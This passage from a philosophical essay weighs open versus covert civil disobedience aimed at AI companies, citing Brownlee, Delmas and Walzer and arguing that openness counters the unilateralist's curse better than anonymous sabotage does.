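Later philosophers have relaxed his requirements. Kimberley Brownlee argues that activists need not give advance notice if doing so would only let the authorities stop them, and that a sincere protester need not welcome punishment. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Delmas goes further and defends some covert or evasive disobedience, such as secretly helping people escape persecution. Her examples are convincing because the secrecy protects the people at risk, whereas someone who anonymously damaged an AI company's property would mainly be protecting themselves.

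Openness matters to the unilateralist's curse because it restores some of the checks that a lone actor escapes. If a group announces its plans, other campaigners can object before anyone acts. The prospect of jail makes people think harder before they act, as Walzer argued about leaks. At a trial, prosecutors can challenge the activist's reasons, and a jury with no stake in the movement hears the evidence. A known group can also answer for its own conduct, whereas nobody can question an anonymous saboteur, and the public may blame every critic of AI for the sabotage.

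Activists who act openly can still be wrong. Ten groups could each announce a harmful blockade, accept the penalty and still go ahead. Advance notice helps only if they are willing to change their minds when people who share their aims ask them to. It also gives the police a chance to intervene, but this is a small drawback for a blockade, because a group kept from the entrance can still make its case from the pavement.
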